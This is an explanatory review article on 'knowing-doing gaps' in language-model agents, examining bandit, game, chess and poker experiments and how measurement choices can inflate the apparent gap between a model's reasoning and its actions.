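# Knowing-doing gaps in language models, and whether they are a form of temptation

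## What does it mean for a language model to know the right action and take another?

A language model has a knowing-doing gap when it shows that it has the knowledge needed for the right action but takes a different one. Researchers have reported this failure since 2024 in models that work as agents, which play games, operate software or choose among options over many steps instead of answering a single question. For example, a model may explain that a certain move ends the game and then make that move. People do this too, and describe it as forgetting, slipping, giving in or being weak-willed. Which of these words, if any, fits a language model depends on what happens between the knowledge and the action.

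### How an agent takes a step

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). By itself it only continues text, one token at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that builds the model's input, reads its output, carries out the action and repeats the process.

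*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of the simple input its agent receives. The agent faces a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and can learn an option's payoff only by trying it. Here the options are five buttons, colored red, green, blue, yellow and orange. The prompt contains instructions about the task (get as much total reward as possible) and the output (think briefly, then finish with ACTION=X), followed by a history of recent choices and payoffs. In the sample, the agent has pressed green twice, for 0.3 and 0.24, blue once for 0.1, orange once for −0.5 and red once for 0.5, but has never pressed yellow.

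The model then writes its reasoning, also called chain of thought, followed by an action. A pattern-matching rule extracts the colour from the output and passes it to the environment, which returns a payoff. The harness adds the result to the history, and the next step begins.

In each step, the plan is the action that the model's own reasoning supports, and the act is the action that the model outputs and the environment carries out. The two can differ because the model predicts the word after "ACTION=" from all the text so far. The reasoning is part of that text and can sway the prediction, but so can the row of payoffs above it and any tendencies left from training.

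Those tendencies come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the network's weights are adjusted to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The model learns facts this way, such as chess openings, along with regularities in how text tends to continue. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, the environment returns a reward, and an update makes the outputs with higher rewards more probable. In Schmied and colleagues' version, the update covers both the reasoning text and the action, while the reward comes from the button's payoff, with a penalty of 5 if the harness can't find a valid action. No term in that reward measures whether the reasoning supports the choice of button.

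Sometimes the recorded action isn't the model's. If the output contains no valid action, the harness in the button experiment presses a button at random, and other harnesses substitute a random legal move or a default such as "north". A count of cases in which a model acted against its own plan has to exclude these.

### Four things that studies count as knowing

"The model knew" can mean at least four things, and studies of the gap don't all mean the same one.

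A model may know the right action in the sense that it can state the right rule. For the buttons, a good rule is UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. To compute the right value, the model must also apply the rule to this history and find the button it picks. A model may also answer correctly when asked separately. To test this, the researcher asks about the task in a fresh conversation and compares the answer with what the agent did in play. Last, a model may carry the information in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes text. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the model may never put it into words.

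A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose we give an agent the five-button history and tell it to follow UCB. It correctly writes that rarely tried options earn a bonus and that untried options go first. It then calculates a score for each colour in the history. Yellow isn't in the history, so it gets no score, and the agent presses red, which has the highest score.

Whether the agent knew better depends on the test for knowing. If stating the rule is enough, the agent knew better, and this is a knowing-doing gap. But if it also had to compute the value correctly, it did not know better, because it made its mistake in the calculation and then planned and chose red, as its own arithmetic supported.

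In a second case, the list does include yellow and the reasoning concludes that yellow is the button to press, but the output still reads ACTION=red. Red is the greedy action, the one that looks best among those already tried. The error here came after the reasoning had finished. The two agents look identical from the environment's side, since both pressed red when yellow was the UCB choice. But only the second raises any question about temptation, because it acted against a conclusion it had reached.

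Schmied and colleagues address this distinction directly in their bandit experiments. They have the model write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and then act. They count the reasoning as correct only if the button the model scores highest is the one with the highest true UCB score, which is a stricter standard than the field began with.

### Where the term came from

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) introduced the phrase "knowing-doing gap" to this field in *BALROG*, a benchmark that tests language models in six existing game environments. These range in difficulty from a small grid world that people solve in seconds to NetHack, a text-based dungeon game that takes people years to master and in which one mistake can end a run of many thousands of turns.

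In the NetHack games, agents often climbed the stairs out of the first level soon after starting, which ends the game at once. When asked about those stairs in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that leaving this way is fatal. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, also described eating rotten food as very dangerous when asked, but often died from eating it in the game.

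Paglieri and colleagues wrote a five-question quiz about beginners' mistakes in NetHack, such as overeating or praying to an angry god, and gave it to seven models. They graded by hand whether the answer matched the NetHack wiki, whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the behaviour, and whether the agent avoided it in play. The models mostly reached the right conclusion, sometimes from wrong facts, but the agents kept eating rotten food and leaving by the stairs.

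This evidence is limited. The exercise is small, and some of the situations in the quiz never came up in play, so there was no behaviour to grade. A larger problem is that the knowledge and the act come from different conversations. The baseline agents output their actions without reasoning text, so they had no plan, in the sense above, to go against. The quiz questions can also hint at the answer. "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food?" points to the danger, whereas in play "eat" is one command in a long list, and NetHack does not label an old corpse as rotten. Eating one may therefore be a lapse of recall, as when a person can answer the question in an exam but doesn't think of it at dinner. Overeating is stronger evidence, because agents died of it even when the prompt they were acting on advised against it.

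Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same idea at about the same time in *LMAct*, and credit BALROG with observing the gap too. They started from chess, where models of that period showed detailed expert knowledge when questioned in words but struggled even to play legal moves. They described this as declarative knowledge that fails to turn into "know-how", a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. To test whether examples would close the gap, they put up to 512 complete episodes of expert play in the prompt, across six tasks that included chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords and an Atari game.

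The examples mostly made little difference. At chess, the models lost nearly every game to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, which the team had weakened further by letting it examine only one position per move. In a control experiment, the test episode was an exact copy of the one in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat the expert's moves. All but one of the models did well, so an inability to produce actions in the right form does not explain the poor results. The models mostly could not work out good actions for a new position.

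That makes chess a doubtful example of the gap, at least on the definition used here. A model can know opening theory and the value of a bishop without knowing the best move in a given position. Ruoss and colleagues measured play, but did not test whether a model that lost a game could have picked out the better move when asked. If it couldn't, it didn't know the right action, so the loss was not a case of knowing one thing and doing another.

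### What has happened to the scores since

The 2024 results are now out of date. BALROG scores progress from 0 to 100, and each task is run 5 to 25 times with different random seeds, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. NetHack scores are based on records of human games. The score for reaching a given depth or experience level is the percentage of human players who went on to win from there, and winning scores 100. In the original paper, the best NetHack score was 1.57%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the best text-only score on MiniHack, a set of smaller puzzles built on the same game, was 15%. In later entries from the public leaderboard, reproduced in *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 6.8% on NetHack and 40% on MiniHack, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 2.0% and 27.5%. The NetHack figures come from few games, and Gemini's has a standard error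 of 3.2 points.

The harness accounts for much of this gap. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play NetHack either with single keystroke-like commands or with ready-made routines such as "explore" and "fight". Average progress rose from 0.69% with single commands to 1.98% with routines. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with single commands and 84% with routines, although its weights were the same.

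In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, using a harness it had written for itself, according to the developer's blog post *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026). The run was not part of the BALROG benchmark, so it isn't on the same leaderboard, but it shows that language models can play NetHack and not only describe it. Kenny still recommends the game as a test because a model can explain an item or a monster perfectly well and then fail to apply the explanation.

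None of these scores measures the gap itself. A long game can go badly because small errors add up, without a single act against a plan. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that three models each got 67.8% of isolated agent decisions right, while the best success rate of any model on whole tasks was 32.9%. Compounding errors alone could produce a difference like this. If a task needs five right decisions in a row and an agent gets each one right 67.8% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish about 14% of the time (0.678^5), even if it never acts against what it knows. To find a knowing-doing gap, researchers have to show that a model knew the right action and took another at the same decision.

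### Two explanations of the same act

The agent in the earlier example concluded in favour of yellow but pressed red. It can "prefer" a button without feeling anything, in the sense that some ranking of the options governs its choices and stays the same when the choice is presented again in different words.

On one account, the agent's ranking changed. It ranked yellow first while reasoning, but red first when it had to output a colour, perhaps because red had the highest listed payoff. It then acted on its ranking at that moment. An agent like this might do better without a red button, and decision theorists reserve the word "temptation" for roughly this situation.

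On the other account, the model ranked yellow first throughout, and the error occurred between its conclusion and its output, as when someone who means to drive to the shops takes the usual turning to work. Removing the red button would prevent this particular error, but so would checking the choice before pressing.

The model may come to prefer something else at the moment of action, or it may fail to do what it still prefers. Neither a single press of red nor a quiz that compares an answer in one conversation with an act in another can distinguish these two accounts.

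## Do models choose the best option in bandit problems once they have worked it out?

In the best-known test of this question, Schmied and colleagues found that a language model worked out which button was best on about nine steps in ten but pressed it on only about two in ten. They tested Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models that Google released in 2024. The failure is narrower than it first appears, because every action they scored as greedy came while the agent still had a button it had never pressed.

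Bandit problems suit the question because an experimenter can compute the right choice from the same history given to the model. At each step the agent can exploit, by pressing the button with the best record so far, or explore, by pressing a less familiar one that may turn out better. Exploring often lowers the expected reward now, and raises the total only if enough of the game is left.

Regret measures what an agent's choices cost it. Each step adds the difference between the true average payoff of the best button and that of the button the agent pressed:

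regret after T steps = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the best button's true average and μ(aₜ) is the true average of the button pressed at step t. An agent that always presses the best button has zero regret. The agent can't calculate its own regret, because the true averages are hidden from it.

### One step with five buttons

UCB handles the trade-off with a score for each button:

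UCB score = average payoff so far + α √(ln t / N)

N is the number of times the agent has pressed that button, t is the step, and α sets the weight on exploration. The second term is the bonus, which shrinks as the agent presses the button more and grows slowly while the agent presses other buttons.

Suppose an agent has made 12 presses in a game of 50. With α = 1 and t = 12, some invented payoffs give these scores:

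| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Green | 3 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.20 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.58 | 1.08 |

A greedy agent presses red, which has the highest average so far. UCB presses yellow, because a single payoff of 0.20 is weak evidence of yellow's true average. If the true averages are 0.5 for red and 0.9 for yellow, an agent that presses red for the remaining 38 steps adds 15.2 to its regret (38 × 0.4). If yellow's true average is only 0.1 and red is the best button, one more press of yellow adds 0.4 to regret.

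If the agent has never pressed yellow, N is zero and the formula divides by zero. The usual convention is to treat the score as infinite, so UCB presses every button once before comparing any of them. This convention greatly affects how to interpret the knowing-doing gap.

### GPT-4 and the best button

An early study found that language models often stopped choosing the best option and never returned to it. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without extra training. In their main problem, each of five buttons gave a reward of either 1 or 0. The best button had a 60% chance of giving 1, and the others had a 40% chance.

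The payoffs are so noisy that total reward over 100 rounds barely distinguishes a good method from a bad one. The team therefore counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the agent never chooses the best button again after a given point. GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each when given the most basic prompt, which asked for an answer without reasoning.

A purely greedy rule can fail if the best button happens to pay 0 on its first press. That button's average is then 0, and any button that has paid out even once will stay above it. The rule never goes back to the best button, so it never gets the payoffs that would correct its estimate.

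The only setup that worked well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a summary of how often the agent had pressed each button and each button's average reward. The same prompt failed without the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not score what GPT-4 had worked out before each choice, so it is unclear whether it had identified the best button and pressed another, or had lost track of the history and not identified the best button.

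### How many buttons the models tried

Schmied and colleagues first measured something simpler, the share of buttons that an agent presses at least once. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 64 bandits with ten buttons and 64 with twenty. Each game lasted 50 steps.

With ten buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons, while the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models did most of this exploring in the first ten steps. When the smallest and largest models played for 100 steps, they still did not try the buttons they had skipped.

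The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this, but favoured the most rewarding button it had already found.

Two other model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, showed the same pattern to varying degrees. With twenty buttons, the best Llama model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen model tried 35%. Larger models did not always try more buttons. With ten buttons, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tried more than the 14-billion-parameter one.

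Labels made a surprisingly large difference. When the options were numbered arms instead of coloured buttons, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model tried almost 90% of them when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. A settled preference for familiar options should not depend so much on what they are called. Numbers may have helped because a missing number is easier to spot in a list than a missing colour.

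Trying every option may also not be the best strategy in a short game. With twenty buttons, UCB must spend 20 of its 50 presses trying each button once, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models ended those games with lower regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game, and consider 50 steps enough for five or ten buttons but too few for twenty. UCB's theoretical guarantees limit how fast regret grows, but they do not make it the best possible player over 50 steps. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on improving exploration without training, nevertheless treats UCB as an upper bound because of those guarantees.

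### Scoring knowledge and action at the same step

Low coverage alone does not show that a model knew better. To test whether it did, Schmied and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model write out the UCB algorithm and its scores before each press, and raised its limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens per step to leave room for the arithmetic. They did not use the two smaller models, which struggled to calculate the scores and put them in the required format.

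The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, making 3,200 decisions. The team counted the model as "knowing" the right button if it gave that button the highest score. They didn't require the exact values to be correct, because the model often made small errors with logarithms and square roots.

To score "doing", they classed each act as optimal, greedy or "other". An act was optimal if the agent chose the button with the highest true UCB score, greedy if it chose the button with the highest UCB score among those it had already tried, and "other" if it did neither. An act that was both optimal and greedy counted as optimal.

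The results, as percentages of all steps, were:

| Reasoning | Greedy act | Optimal act | Other act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper gives two figures for greedy acts after correct reasoning. The introduction gives 64%, both in the 2025 preprint and in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The results section gives 58%, next to 21% for optimal acts. The counts show that the two figures are percentages of different totals. Greedy acts after correct reasoning make up 58.1% of all steps, which is 64% of the steps with correct reasoning. Optimal acts make up 24% of the steps with correct reasoning.

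The share of correct reasoning also varies, from 87% in the main text to 89% in an appendix and 90.3% if you add up the cells. None of this changes the overall picture. Random presses by the harness are also unlikely to explain the gap, because the 27-billion-parameter model produced no invalid actions in the ten-button coverage test when it reasoned in writing.

### One untried button can count at every step

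Once the agent has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best of all the buttons, so a greedy act counts as optimal. A greedy act can therefore differ from the optimal one only while some button is untried. Until the agent has tried them all, an untried button always has the top score, because its score is infinite.

In the five-button example, pressing red counts as "other" because the agent has already tried yellow once. If the agent had never tried yellow, pressing red would count as "greedy". The test's "greedy" class therefore leaves out a common kind of greediness, in which an agent tries every option once and then keeps choosing the one with the highest average reward.

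This also affects how much evidence the 58% provides. An agent might try six of ten buttons in its first six steps and never touch the other four. Those six acts are optimal, and the remaining 44 can all count as greedy, which gives the same tally as an agent that made 44 unrelated mistakes.

Gemma acted greedily after reasoning correctly in an average of 29 of the 50 decisions per game (58.1%). The prompt changed by little more than one new line of history from one step to the next. Schmied and colleagues also evaluated their models at temperature zero, so a model always output its most probable next token. Successive decisions in a game were therefore far from independent, and the effective sample size is closer to 64 games than to 3,200 decisions.

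Each of those steps is still a mismatch, because the model had given the top score to an untried button and then pressed a familiar one. But the count may reflect a single lasting reluctance to try new buttons, so it is weak evidence that the model acts against its conclusions in general.

Ties are a smaller problem. Untried buttons all have an infinite score, and the appendix on scoring gives no rule for choosing among them. If the scoring code accepts only one as the top button, an agent that presses a different untried button is marked "other", even though UCB permits either. This may account for some of the 10.6%.

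### What the model wrote before it pressed green

Schmied and colleagues print one response in full to illustrate the gap. The model has pressed a button eleven times, always blue or green. It writes the UCB formula correctly and calculates scores of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. It gives the untried buttons an infinite score and says it will explore them later. It then states that green has the highest UCB value and presses green.

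The model wrote in its closing explanation that the untried buttons are "highly prioritized for exploration", but that green's score is "high enough to warrant another try". It also made a small arithmetic error, giving green's average as 0.92 instead of 0.79. This doesn't affect the scoring, since the model gave the infinite scores to the right buttons.

Under the test, this response counts as correct reasoning followed by a greedy act. But if the plan is the action that the model's own reasoning supports, it is hard to say that the plan was to press an untried button. The scores supported an untried button, but the model concluded that it should press green, and it did. The mismatch was within the reasoning text, between the scores and the conclusion, whereas an agent that concludes "yellow" and then outputs "red" acts against its conclusion.

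The 58% figure does not distinguish between these two failures. A model could write "later" next to the untried buttons on every turn and never try them, without once acting against its stated conclusion.

The model may not have understood that an infinite score beats a finite one. Schmied and colleagues tried to rule this out in preliminary experiments by telling the model to prioritise untried buttons, and that actions with infinite scores are strictly better and should always come first. They report similar findings with these prompts, but give no separate figures. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but does not show where in the response the model went wrong.

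### Pressing every button first

The simplest remedy was to make the model press every button once at the start of the game, then let it choose freely. Schmied and colleagues call this the try-all strategy. They tested it on ten-button bandits, where it lowered regret for all three sizes of Gemma 2. In the preprint, they add that the 27-billion-parameter model "almost closes the gap" to UCB, but in the conference version they say only that the improvements were large.

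So the model can choose well once its history contains a payoff for every button. It mainly has trouble trying buttons it hasn't pressed yet, and much less trouble comparing the payoffs it has seen. This fits the coverage results, and means a few lines of ordinary code can prevent most of the lost reward.

After the forced round there are no untried buttons, so no act can be scored as greedy, and the largest cell in the table would fall to zero whatever the model does. That drop would not show that the model then follows its own UCB scores. Regret is a fairer measure, but a rough one, because an agent that always presses the button with the highest average may also do well over the remaining 40 steps.

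We also can't tell from the remedy why the model avoided the untried buttons. It would help an agent that came to prefer a familiar payoff at the moment of choice as much as one that wanted to explore throughout but kept drawing the wrong conclusion from its scores.

### A repeat on a smaller model

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Their main project was a method for training agents that answer questions about scientific papers to draft a plan before using tools. They used the bandit test to check whether this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The test had 64 bandits, each with three buttons and 50 steps, and the prompt supplied the UCB formula.

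The untrained model's reasoning was correct at only 13.7% of steps, and the model then pressed the right button at 41.6% of those. After training, its reasoning was correct at 16.5% of steps, and it pressed the right button at 50.3% of those.

Gemma usually identified the top button and then pressed another, while the smaller Qwen model seldom identified it. Guessing among three buttons would be right about a third of the time, so 13.7% is suspiciously low. Poor arithmetic alone would not obviously push a model below chance. Missing or badly formatted scores might, and those were among the reasons Schmied and colleagues left out their smaller models.

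The improvement from training is also measured on little data. The reasoning was correct at 13.7% of 3,200 steps, or about 440, and steps from the same game are not independent. The trained model seems to have acted on correct reasoning somewhat more often. But the probe is weak evidence about whether the gap in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model is typical, because Qwen made most of its errors when it had not worked out the correct answer.

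### Results from 2026

Newer studies still find too little exploration, though most test small or mid-sized models, or tasks that differ from the button game. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models two options. In one version, both paid out 25% of the time, and in the other, one paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The models explored too little in both versions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed how their choices looked more than it changed their underlying strategy.

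In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times which of two other agents to delegate work to. Over 30 runs, the models tended to pick one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, even though it was the worse one in many runs. The UCB algorithm settled on the better agent but still tried the other occasionally.

The names of the options can strongly affect how well a model does. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave options names that implied, rightly or wrongly, which was best. In a five-option bandit with misleading names, Qwen3-32B had tried an average of only 1.1 options by turn nine, and its regret was 0.97 on a normalised scale. With helpful names it tried just as few, but its regret was 0.06. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, tried 2.67 options with the misleading names and had a regret of 0.60. These models seem to have relied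 heavily on the names, which is a different failure from working out the best option and then not choosing it.

The newest results, from October 2026, include larger models. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models search 160,000 candidate proteins in a simulated laboratory, with 60 noisy measurements. At each turn, a model could test new candidates or re-test ones that had looked good. Most candidates did not work, and the environment rejected orders for those.

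On the main, artificially generated set of candidates, simple scripted strategies spent between 24% and 38% of their measurements on re-tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spent 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was much closer to the scripts, at 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent less than the scripts, at 14%, and often chose its final candidate based on a single reading. All five finished with a worse candidate than a basic script that tried small changes to the best candidate it had found so far.

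Karim and Keon then investigated why three of the models re-tested candidates so much. Neither a tidy summary of past readings nor a note on how the candidates' values were built up changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models. On real protein data, the list also brought the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 most of the way to the guessing script's level.

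This resembles the try-all result, since in both cases the agents did better when something outside the model supplied the new options. But the reason may be different. In the button game, the prompt names every button, so an agent can't run out of new ones until it has pressed them all. In the protein search, the agent has to invent each new candidate, and it may re-test an old one because it has no good idea for another. Karim and Keon scored only how the agents spent their measurements and how good the final choice was, so their results don't show whether any order went against a model's own plan.

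## Does the gap appear in games and tool use, and how much of it is a measuring error?

Researchers have reported knowing-doing gaps in coordination games, poker and tool use, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how they identify the model's plan. In one poker experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, seemed to act against its conclusion 26.4% of the time by one method and 0.7% by another. In a bandit problem, researchers can compare the model's scores with the true ones, as in the table of Gemma's reasoning and acts. In games and tool use, they usually have to infer the plan from loose prose, a separate prompt or a message to the user, and any of these can make the model appear to depart from its plan when it didn't.

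### Predicting a partner's moves

An early example comes from Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, later published in a journal. They had GPT-4 play ten-round games with two players and two options. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players score only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. The options are usually described as football and ballet, but Akata and colleagues called them F and J so that the names would not suggest an answer. They allowed GPT-4 only one token per move, so it could not reason in writing.

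GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do when they play this game repeatedly. GPT-4 could have matched it by alternating too, but kept choosing the option it preferred, so it failed to match its partner about every other round. Renaming the options, changing their order and replacing points with dollars or coins made no difference. When the team changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched to that one and stuck to it.

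The team then tested whether GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. When it played and also had to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were right from round 5. When it only watched a game between two other players, they were right from round 3. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in round 6.

So GPT-4 could work out the pattern, but it may not have done so in the original game, where nothing prompted it to make a prediction. Once the prediction was in the text, GPT-4 could use it to make its next choice. If GPT-4 had wanted its favourite option badly enough to give up points, it would have had the same reason to choose that option after predicting. The result therefore fits a failure to use knowledge better than a change in what GPT-4 preferred. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4 ran at temperature zero against a fixed program, so each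 version of the test is little more than a single game. Sticking to a favourite can also be a sensible way to bargain with a partner who might give in, and GPT-4 had only a few rounds to learn that this one never would.

In the same paper, GPT-4's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like a gap but isn't one. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. After its partner had defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It also defected in every round when the team told it in advance that the partner would defect once and cooperate from then on. Defecting earned GPT-4 the most points, so this seemingly unforgiving play did not conflict with what it knew. When the team told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

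### Poker reasoning graded by another model

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap by comparing models' written reasoning with their actions in Limit Texas Hold'em and Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker with a six-card deck. They sampled 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models and had GPT-4.1-mini grade how well each matched the action that followed. A 0 meant the reasoning clearly pointed to a different action, a 1 meant it was mixed or ambiguous, and a 2 meant it fully supported the action. The average scores ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

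These averages mix contradictions with unclear writing. If p₀ is the share of pieces graded 0 and p₁ the share graded 1, then

average = 2 − p₁ − 2p₀

An average of 1.88 could mean that 6% of the pieces contradicted the action and the rest fully supported it, or that 12% were ambiguous and none contradicted it. For 1.53, the share of contradictions could be from zero to 23.5%. The scores set an upper limit on how often these models acted against clear reasoning, but they don't show that it happened.

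The check on the grader was also weak. Dai and colleagues used GPT-5 to prepare 20 pieces of professional-style reasoning, and the grader gave all of them a 2. This shows that the grader can score consistent reasoning correctly, but not how often it misses a contradiction or reports one that isn't there. The team adjusted the grading instructions on a small set of good, medium and poor examples, but gave no error rate for them.

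One of the paper's main examples does not match its printed transcript. In the text, Qwen2.5-3B holds a three and a ten, reasons that folding is best, and then raises. In the transcript, the model holds a two and a ten, calls this "a decent hand", concludes that raising is best, and raises. That is bad poker, but the action matches the model's conclusion.

A transcript from GPT-4o is a better example, although the team uses it to illustrate other flaws. The model holds a king and a ten, and argues that the hand isn't strong enough to continue and that folding avoids marginal situations. It then concludes that calling is best, but answers "fold". The answer contradicts the stated conclusion but agrees with most of the argument before it. Whether this is a knowing-doing gap depends on which part of the text counts as the plan.

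### Reading the conclusion from a tag

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) deals with this problem by splitting the path to an action into two steps. The model first goes from its evidence to a stated decision (the reasoning-to-conclusion step), then from that decision to the action it outputs (the conclusion-to-act step). An agent fails in the first step if it gives yellow the top score but concludes that it should press red, and in the second if it concludes "yellow" but presses red.

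Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves and measured the step from conclusion to action in two ways. In the first, a program searched the model's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the model's conclusion. In the second, the prompt told the model to write its decision on a separate line, after the word DECISION, before giving its action in a fixed format.

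| Model | Mismatch by phrase search | Replies the search could read | Mismatch by tag | Replies with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not usable | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search did badly because models mention options they go on to reject. If a model writes that it should raise, but that calling would be best with a weaker hand, the search picks up "call". When the model then raises, as it said it would, the search records a contradiction.

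Haiku's prompt may have changed along with the method. Wang gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 1.2% around the 0.7% figure. That is too narrow for the 387 decisions Haiku made with the ordinary step-by-step prompt, but it fits the 1,928 from a separate run with a more detailed prompt. Gemini's two figures seem to come from the same set of decisions, and the drop between them is almost as steep, so the method of reading probably explains most of the difference.

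The low figure shows that these models very rarely change course between a clearly written decision and the action, but not how often an agent that writes no tag departs from its reasoning. The tag comes just before the action, so the model has to repeat a word it has only just written. If it abandons its plan, it may already have done so by the time it writes the tag. Having to write a tag may also make a model more consistent than it would otherwise be.

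### A hand that called for a raise

To study the reasoning-to-conclusion step, Wang had Haiku write out the inputs to its decision, including its equity (its estimated chance of winning the pot) and the pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call). The prompt also gave Haiku a rule to restate: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

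In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05), far below Haiku's equity. Haiku restated the rule correctly but wrote "call", explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". If this was an error, Haiku made it in going from the numbers to the decision.

Wang compared Haiku's 1,928 decisions with a reference that applied the same kind of rule to equity estimated from 500 simulated deals. Haiku agreed with the reference 62.1% of the time. Wang could classify 653 of the disagreements:

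- In 37.8%, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, its inputs were reasonable, but its decision did not follow from the rule.
- In 28.8%, the hand was close to a threshold.

Haiku misapplied the rule in 11.3% of all its decisions, while its action failed to match its tag in only 0.7%. Most of the inconsistency therefore arises between its reasoning and its conclusion. But about two-thirds of the classified disagreements are not knowing-doing gaps, because Haiku either misjudged its chances or faced a close decision.

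DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions. More than a third of its replies had no usable answer, because the model sometimes stopped before writing one. Wang argues that these missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference from Haiku.

It's also unclear whether Haiku should have raised. Wang chose the rule as a simple, fixed point of comparison and does not present it as ideal play. Pot odds show whether calling is better than folding. Suppose a call costs 10 chips and brings the pot to 60, which gives pot odds of 0.167. With no further betting, calling with an equity of 0.42 gains 15.2 chips on average (0.42 × 60 − 10), and folding gains nothing. This calculation leaves out the value of a raise, which depends on how often opponents would fold and which hands they would continue with. The number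 of opponents, which Haiku mentioned, affects that value. Overriding the rule may therefore not have been bad poker, and Wang did not consider chips won or lost when scoring the decisions.

The rule also came from the prompt. Haiku restated it because the instructions told it to, which is different from judging that a raise was best. This resembles Gemma's bandit transcript, in which Gemma reached a conclusion that contradicted its own scores and then acted on that conclusion.

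### Why nearly all the departures were cautious

When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more passive action than the rule required in 99.5% of cases. Wang argues that poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions, so Haiku must be biased towards caution. The errors were also large, with Haiku's stated equity averaging 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

The argument is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the rule mostly allows only passive errors. Raising is the most aggressive option, so any departure from "raise" is passive, and the rule calls for a raise very often. If nobody has bet, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule calls for a raise with any equity above 0.05, which covers almost every hand. A model that ignored the rule and acted at random would also look cautious. To measure a real bias, Wang would have to compare Haiku's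 departures with how often the rule called for each action.

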